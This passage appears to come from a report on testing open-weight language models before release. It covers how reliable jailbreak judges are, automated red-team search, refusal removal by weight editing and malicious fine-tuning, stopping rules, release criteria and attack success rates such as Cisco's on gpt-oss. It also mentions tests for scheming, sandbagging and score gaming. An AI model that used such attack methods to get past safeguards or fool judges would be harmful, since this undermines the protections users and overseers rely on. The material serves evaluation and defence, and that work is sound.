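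The choice of judge could reverse a comparison. Llama 2 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 according to one classifier, at 4.4% against 1.9%, although this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama 3 was more vulnerable according to OpenAI's tool, at 7.7% against 3.5%. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

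The hand labels come from one person and aren't a perfect standard either. For requests about weapons or hacking, the researcher counted a response as a success if it gave steps, even if they wouldn't work. This is a sensible rule for a refusal test, but a capability test needs an expert to judge whether the help would work. Teams should score refusal and capability separately and decide how to treat partial answers, which *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts as successes.

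Judges that miss successes are a particular problem when a test finds none. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automated judging system with human labels on 600 responses. They agreed on 89%, which sounds good, but the system missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in hacking. If a judge catches a fraction s of real successes and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless responses, then

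observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If a judge detects 67% of successful attacks and makes no false alarms, an observed success rate of 10% means a true rate of about 15%. Correcting for the missed successes also raises the upper bound for 0 observed successes in 179 requests from 1.7% to about 2.5%.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses in a set of 596. Adding one refusal sentence before the harmful text changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. Tech Against Terrorism found in its benchmark that real models also write answers that open with a refusal and then give harmful content.

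False alarms matter most for any-strategy rates, because every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make one. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, at random. With 115 attempts per request, as in the prefilling study, the judge would flag at least one response for 69% of requests. Requiring two judges to agree reduces this risk. Running plain requests as a control also helps, because frequent false alarms would raise the control's success rate too.

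Before relying on a judge, a team should label a sample of responses by hand, including some that the judge classified as harmless. The sample should include responses from both the model under test and its altered copies, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges checked on one model's responses do worse on other models' responses.

### Searching for new failures

A fixed list of requests can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. Automated search can help, but a program rewarded only for successful attacks tends to find one weakness and produce many variations on it.

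Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a search that rewards variety as well as severity. It starts with example prompts in six categories, and a language model writes new ones from them. The program then changes the wording, structure or context of these prompts, keeps those that cause worse failures or differ from earlier ones, and repeats. Keyword rules and a comparison with known failures help to score the responses, and experts check the findings. The aim is to maximise the total severity score within a limit on the number of prompts, while maintaining a minimum level of diversity and finding at least one failure in a minimum share of categories.

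The researchers compared the search with other methods on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, giving each method the same number of queries. They also ran versions of the search with one constraint removed.

| Method | Confirmed failures | Categories with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Published attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 | 6 of 6 |
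| Full search | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| Search without the diversity constraint | 39 | 4 of 6 |
| Search without the category constraint | 44 | 2 of 6 |

Without the category constraint, the search found almost as many failures, but they all fell into two categories. A team that looked only at the total would have seen little difference.

The comparison with human experts is less impressive than it looks, because people generally do better by thinking about each query and gain little from sending many. The categories, which include deception, deliberate underperformance and gaming a scoring rule, also have little to do with weapons or hacking. Realistic but invented personal data counted as a leak. The results therefore support the search method but don't show how many dangerous requests gpt-oss-20b would answer.

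The category constraint also differs from what testers usually mean by coverage, because it counts a category only when the search finds a failure there. A category with no failures would count as uncovered even after a thorough search. A developer adapting the method should instead set a minimum number of attempts for each cell of the coverage table.

### When the discovery curve flattens

Teams often plot the number of different failures they have found against the time spent, and stop when the curve levels off. In a 20-hour run by Wei and colleagues, an automated search found 47 different failures in a model, while human experts found 12. The curves for the experts and the other methods rose early and then flattened, so someone who saw only the experts' curve might have concluded that the model had few failures left to find.

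A flat curve therefore shows only that the current methods have stopped finding new failures. The full search may also have been close to its limit. Its curve was still rising at the end of the run, but doubling the maximum number of prompts from 1,000 to 2,000 produced only two more failures. The search attacks the model only through prompts, so its curve doesn't show what someone could do by editing the weights.

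For ordinary use, testers can more rigorously estimate what they have missed. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of conversations observed. If 40 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 conversations, that chance is about 4%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) develops an upper bound on this chance. Testers can check the bound after every conversation and stop at any point without invalidating it, whereas an ordinary 95% bound fails if they keep checking it and stop when they like the result.

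The method still requires a lot of testing. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which they sampled repeatedly. The chance of an unseen kind of failure began at about 15%, and it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this chance had fallen below 10%. When an automated judge did most of the scoring, one version of the method needed only 896 human labels but 8,943 sessions. That may suit a developer with cheap computing and few experts.

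The method assumes that the test sessions come from the same distribution as later use, or differ from it in a way that the testers know. The developer of a hosted service can sample from past conversations, but the developer of an open-weight model has at best a rough idea of what people will do with it, and attackers will seek out unusual cases. Li and colleagues also point out that their bound ignores how severe a failure is. It would count a new way to break a spreadsheet the same as a new way to obtain a toxin.

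*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers both sampling from past use and searching for rare failures, and notes that the two methods rest on different assumptions. Testers have good reason to do both, because sampling gives a failure rate but can miss rare disasters, which a search can find without showing how often they would happen.

### Are refusal tests worth running?

A sceptic could say that refusal tests are pointless for open-weight models because attackers can get a copy without refusals, so a good refusal score measures a safeguard they won't face.

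Results from Wan and colleagues, who also edited the same two Llama models to remove their refusals, support part of this objection. All eight judges found that this worked better than the prompt attack, by 58 to 91 percentage points, though they disagreed about many details. A developer that ran only the prompt attack would have reported a success rate of about 5% for models that will answer most harmful requests after a simple edit.

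Refusal tests are still useful because many people use the model as released, often through an app or a hosting company. A teenager asking about self-harm on a school's chatbot gets whatever protection the original model and the school's filters provide. Companies need the refusal rate to choose between models and to have a baseline when they fine-tune one. They also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests.

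The argument is weaker for novices with bad intentions. Refusals may stop someone who acts on impulse or gives up after one try, but not someone who searches for an "uncensored" model. Nobody seems to know how many would-be attackers belong to each group, so a developer shouldn't assume that most of them give up.

Refusal tests don't measure the risk from capable attackers, who can remove a model's refusals. Zero successes in 3,000 requests puts an upper bound of 0.1% on one attack's success rate against the original model, but that bound doesn't apply to a copy with its refusals removed, however many tests are run on the original. Refusal tests should still be part of the plan, but they are easy to automate and shouldn't take specialists' time away from testing altered copies.

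### When to stop

When to stop testing depends on what the team wants to learn. To estimate how often a model fails ordinary users, the team should choose an acceptable failure rate and calculate the sample size from that. For a rate of 0.1% and a judge that catches 67% of failures, it needs about 4,500 realistic conversations without an observed failure. If a failure appears, the team should report the rate or fix the model and start again with new conversations. A model that passes could still fail 1,000 times in a million conversations.

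The method that Li and colleagues propose is better suited to a company that builds a product on the model, because the company can sample from its own users' requests. The company can stop testing when the bound on unseen kinds of failure falls below its chosen threshold. The bound applies only to the system tested, so the company needs to test again if it adopts a new system prompt, tool or version of the model.

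Comparing two models can take more requests than teams expect. To detect a difference between success rates of 4% and 5% with 80% probability, a team would need roughly 6,700 independent requests per model. Wan and colleagues had 520 per model, which is why their hand labels couldn't show whether Llama 3 was more vulnerable. A team that can't run that many requests should report that the models are too close to rank.

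When testing prompt-based attacks, a team can stop much sooner if an attack works. If it succeeds on 20 out of 20 varied requests, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 86%. If the attacks fail, the team should test every cell in its plan, retry at least some requests several times, then bring in a second team that hasn't seen the first team's work.

When two teams test the same model, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it may have found about half of all that exist, which suggests a total of 30. The teams know of 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the weaknesses that are easiest to find. They can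 stop when the second team finds almost nothing new, but their conclusion applies only to the kinds of attack they tried.

When simulating a capable attacker, a team can assume that refusals will fail. It should keep measuring what altered copies of the model can do until it has both spent as much effort as that attacker would and found that further methods no longer raise the capability score by more than the margin of error. The methods have to differ, since ten more runs of the same fine-tuning could all miss the same improvement. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss had roughly reached that point in hacking, but an attacker with better software might still have achieved more with the model. The team should therefore report its highest score as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

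## From test results to a release decision

After testing, a developer must decide whether to publish the weights. The most important test scores are lower bounds on what an attacker could do with the model. The same scores can justify different decisions, depending on whether the developer compares the model with a fixed limit on dangerous capability, compares it with models people can already download, or requires the model's safeguards to withstand a certain amount of attack.

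### Rules for deciding

| Rule | Result that stops the release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute capability threshold | An altered copy reaches a level of dangerous capability that the developer fixed in advance | The developer sets the limit, can move it, and measures it only indirectly |
| Marginal risk | An altered copy is clearly more dangerous, or easier to misuse, than the open models already available | Each release raises the baseline for the next |
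| Standard of safeguards | An attacker with a stated budget gets past the built-in safeguards | Almost every current model fails unless the test leaves out attacks on the weights |

OpenAI applied an absolute threshold when it argued that even a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares Muse Spark, a closed model from Meta, with Meta's own risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control (a model acting against the wishes of the people who run it).

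When a model crosses a threshold, a company that hosts it can strengthen its filters or tighten access, but a developer planning an open release has to change the model or withhold the weights.

The developer also needs a margin below the threshold, because attackers will keep improving their methods after the release. Suppose it will not release any model that scores above 60 on a test of dangerous biology. An altered copy scores 52, with a margin of error of 4 points, and the developer expects attackers to gain another 6 points within a year. Adding both to the score gives 62, so the developer should withhold the weights even though the measured score is below the limit. The 6 points are a guess, but leaving them out would assume that attackers will make no progress.

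Thinking Machines, the American company led by Mira Murati, judged its first open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, by their marginal risk. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. The company also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and running them, would make harmful capability easier to use.

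Ease of use deserves attention in a release decision because capability tests don't measure it. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the full model needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory, but a compressed version needs only 180 GB and can run on a single data-centre chip. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on Mac Studio desktop computers. A model that only matches an existing one on a hacking test could still add risk if many more people can run it privately.

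The marginal-risk rule also needs a numerical threshold. Thinking Machines doesn't define how large a difference must be to count as "material", and a developer that hasn't decided this in advance can call almost any increase immaterial. The company describes its post as a high-level framework, though, and not a complete release standard.

A safeguard standard is the hardest rule to apply to open-weight models. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make an attack take more work. The standard therefore has to specify an attacker, such as one with $10,000 and a week. Since the attacks in TamperBench defeated the safeguards of all 21 models it covered, a strict version of this rule would probably stop nearly every release. Under a version that requires only prompt testing, developers could release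 models whose refusals anyone could remove the next day. Casper and colleagues also warn that, without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

Removing knowledge from a model could make this rule more workable. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific findings, such as protocols, reagents and experimental conditions, which a model learns from particular documents and couldn't easily infer. A developer could then require that an altered copy still lack this knowledge after a set amount of retraining. The company concedes that a capable model might infer what the filter removed, and that the line between dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be too blurred to separate the two reliably.

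An absolute threshold seems the best main rule for the most severe harms, because it doesn't loosen when a competitor publishes something dangerous. A comparison with existing models is more useful below that threshold, where it can show whether delaying release would prevent much harm.

### What developers have published

Outsiders can judge a release decision only if the developer publishes the evidence for it, and in 2025 few did. Casper and colleagues picked the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released language models that year, and read the documentation of each one's most-downloaded model. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing copies. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported tests on altered copies. The researchers caution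 that a developer may have used a method without mentioning it.

They also wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. This is no longer true if the Inkling models count as frontier models. Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested the copies on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It reports that they provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

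Thinking Machines says that Inkling and Inkling-Small are not the most capable models at the frontier. But they were competitive with many open models of their time. On a general capability index in the Inkling-Small model card, Inkling scored 41% and Inkling-Small 40%, while five other open models scored 34% to 40%. The comparison did not include GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June.

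OpenAI's test was also more demanding because it included further training in biology and hacking, while Thinking Machines describes only training for compliance. The Inkling result is therefore good evidence about what the models already knew, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded attacker could teach them.

| Release | Tests on altered copies | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI removed refusals and trained the model further in biology and hacking | SecureBio, on biology |
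| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines trained copies to comply with harmful requests | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research |
| Kimi K3 | None in the joint British and American assessment | UK AISI / CAISI, on hacking |

Thinking Machines divided the outside testing by subject. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of the four found capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. But its post summarises the findings without scores, so readers have to trust the company's judgement of what is comparable.

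Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, calls the company's first model card much shorter than he has come to expect from American laboratories, and finds almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on training data. The later card for Inkling-Small does give refusal scores. All ten models in its table score between 97.4% and 99.4% on StrongREJECT, so a reader who saw only that test would think they were about equally safe. Their scores differ far more on the adversarial part of another benchmark, FORTRESS, where Inkling-Small scores 71.6% and the others range from 32.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 91.3% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

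When Meta announced its updated framework, it said its safety reports would include risk assessments, evaluation results, the reasons for its deployment decisions and any limitations it was still working on. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) relays Meta's statements that it gave Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026, extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that the model passed release criteria based on the company's scaling framework. Those statements would be much more useful alongside the criteria, the attacks and the scores. The report on the closed Muse Spark can't substitute for these details, because it covers a hosted model.

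Moonshot measured how much removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's hacking skill. This is the right kind of evidence for an open release because it concerns capability rather than refusal. Outsiders can test the published weights, but to confirm that the filtering caused the reduction, they would also need the version Moonshot trained without it.

### Releasing in stages

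A developer can release a model in stages, offering it first through its own service and publishing the weights later if the evidence supports doing so. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company previewed Inkling-Small the same day but held back its weights for further testing. The company published those weights on 30 July.

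The interval lets outside testers examine the model while the developer can still change it. It also lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model, and gives defenders time to repair weaknesses the model can find. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences before the public could use the model.

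Thinking Machines proposes a further stage in which customers can fine-tune a model on the provider's servers without downloading it. This gives them much of the freedom of open weights, while the provider can still monitor use and withdraw access. It allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access but less than publishing the weights. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. Even so, hosted fine-tuning lets testers examine altered copies of a model, which they can't do through an ordinary API.

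A developer that blocks harmful training data on this service learns less about what people will do with the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore expect that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open release will usually not want to restrict the data. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. However, an attacker who expects the weights to be public next week can avoid the monitored service and wait. Seeing little misuse on the service is therefore weak evidence that few people want to misuse the model.

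UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Four days is enough time to postpone a release, but hardly enough to retrain a model of that size and test it again. The assessment was also preliminary and covered only hacking, so Moonshot couldn't have used it to clear the model on biological risks.

An announced date puts pressure on the developer too. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines, 5 November 2026) announced that the model was available through Tinker with closed weights and that the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after external safety testing and red teaming. Testing before publishing the weights is the right order, but a bad result would have forced the company to disappoint customers who already expected them. A developer can reduce this pressure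 by announcing beforehand which results would stop the release. Thinking Machines has said it plans to publish such stop conditions as part of a more detailed framework.

Other kinds of partial access exist but aren't yet practical for large models. In split deployment, the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the server's part when it is small, and that how much harder this gets as that part grows is not well understood. The computers must also exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which many users wouldn't have. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, so a developer could distribute an encrypted model and keep control of its inputs. But current systems handle only models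 with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than Inkling-Small has.

### Delaying or withholding the weights

The argument for delay rests largely on the fact that a developer can end a delay at any time but can't undo a release. Let p be the chance that another month of testing would reveal a severe flaw, H the harm that the flaw would cause after release, s the share of that harm that people couldn't cause with another available model, and B the benefit lost by waiting a month. Then the delay is worthwhile if

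p × s × H > B

In an invented example, B is 1, H is 200 and p is 1%. If nothing comparable is available, s is 1 and the left side is 2, which is more than B, so the developer should wait. If attackers could cause 70% of the harm with another model, s is 0.3 and the left side falls to 0.6, which is less than B, so the developer should release. Much of the dispute is about s and B, which nobody can measure well.

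Supporters of open weights think B is large. According to CBS News, the companies that signed the July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, expertise in training and deploying AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Withholding a model may also achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar one a month later.

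The case for withholding is stronger when a model is well ahead of other open models, because s is then close to 1. Defenders also need time to act on the flaws a model finds. Thinking Machines, which favours open weights, acknowledges that the same hacking skill could help defenders patch flaws first or help attackers exploit large numbers of unpatched systems.

These arguments don't lead to the same answer for every model. Casper and colleagues think that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might seriously hinder science or concentrate power. A decision to withhold can also be temporary. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today may become less risky to release as defences improve. But the delay helps only if defenders use it, so a developer that withholds a model for their sake should give some of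 them access in the meantime.

### What official guidance asks

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, so a company can't escape the law's safety duties for its most powerful models by publishing the weights. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish its weights.

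Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, calls for safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. For open weights, this standard is hard to meet without tampering tests. The chapter's examples of safeguards include staged access and initially withholding the weights. Companies set their own levels of acceptable risk and must justify them, so the code doesn't supply the number missing from any of the decision rules.

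In its nonbinding draft guideline on misuse risk, NIST advises developers to manage that risk before they deploy a model and to consider how much the model adds to what people can already do. A developer could follow that advice and still reach the wrong decision if it tested only the original model.

### Who tests what after release

Once the weights are public, the developer's tests cover only part of what people will use. A host may compress the model and add a filter, and a company may then connect it to its own documents and tools. The host and the company each have to test what they changed.

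| Who | What to test | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The bare weights, altered copies and common compressed versions | Before every new release |
| Host | The copy it serves, with its own format, chat template and filters | After changing any of these |
| Deployer | The finished application, with its documents, tools, permissions and intended users | After fine-tuning, or after changing the model, the host, a filter or a tool |

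Thinking Machines found that Inkling-Small sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play, and the model card recommends that deployers add filters instead of relying on the model's refusals. It also asks them to test the model for their own purpose, language and users, and to add monitoring and rate limits. It advises against using the model for medical, legal or safety-critical decisions without further fine-tuning, testing in that field and human oversight.

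A small company can't repeat the developer's tests for biological weapons and doesn't need to. It should spend its time on the failures that its own users could cause or suffer. A school that builds an AI tutor, for example, should have testers write to it as distressed pupils, in every language the pupils use, and check that the tutor's alerts reach a person.

Deployers also need to test how often a filter flags harmless messages. Suppose users send a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 90 harmful messages and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flagged message in 100 will be harmful. A deployer that tested the filter only on harmful messages would not discover this until after release, when its staff couldn't keep up with the alerts.

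### The gpt-oss-safeguard test

A deployer can also choose the wrong model by relying on its name. Shortly after gpt-oss, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version fine-tuned to classify text according to a safety policy. It is meant for filtering and labelling content, and OpenAI recommends the original gpt-oss for chat. But Cisco tested both versions as chatbots because anyone can deploy open weights that way, and it added no filters or other protections.

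| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

In these overall figures, the safeguard versions did worse than the originals at both sizes and in both tests, although Cisco describes their benefits as mixed. The multi-turn rates all match whole numbers out of 98, so Cisco probably ran about 98 conversations per model. At that sample size, each rate has a margin of error of up to ten points. The gaps of 17 and 12 points between the original and safeguard versions are probably real, but gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b are too close to rank.

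Even the same company's results for the same model can differ widely. In Cisco's earlier comparison of open-weight models, the attack success rates for gpt-oss-20b were about half those in its later test. The attacks or the scoring probably changed, since the weights didn't. A deployer that tests a system before and after adding a filter should use the same attacks and judge both times, or it may mistake a change in the test for an effect of the filter.

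Cisco didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard as a filter, so the results don't show that it is a bad one. To find out whether it is, a deployer would put it in front of gpt-oss, attack the two together, and compare the results with those for gpt-oss alone. Cisco sells a competing layer of protection, which is another reason for deployers to run this comparison themselves.
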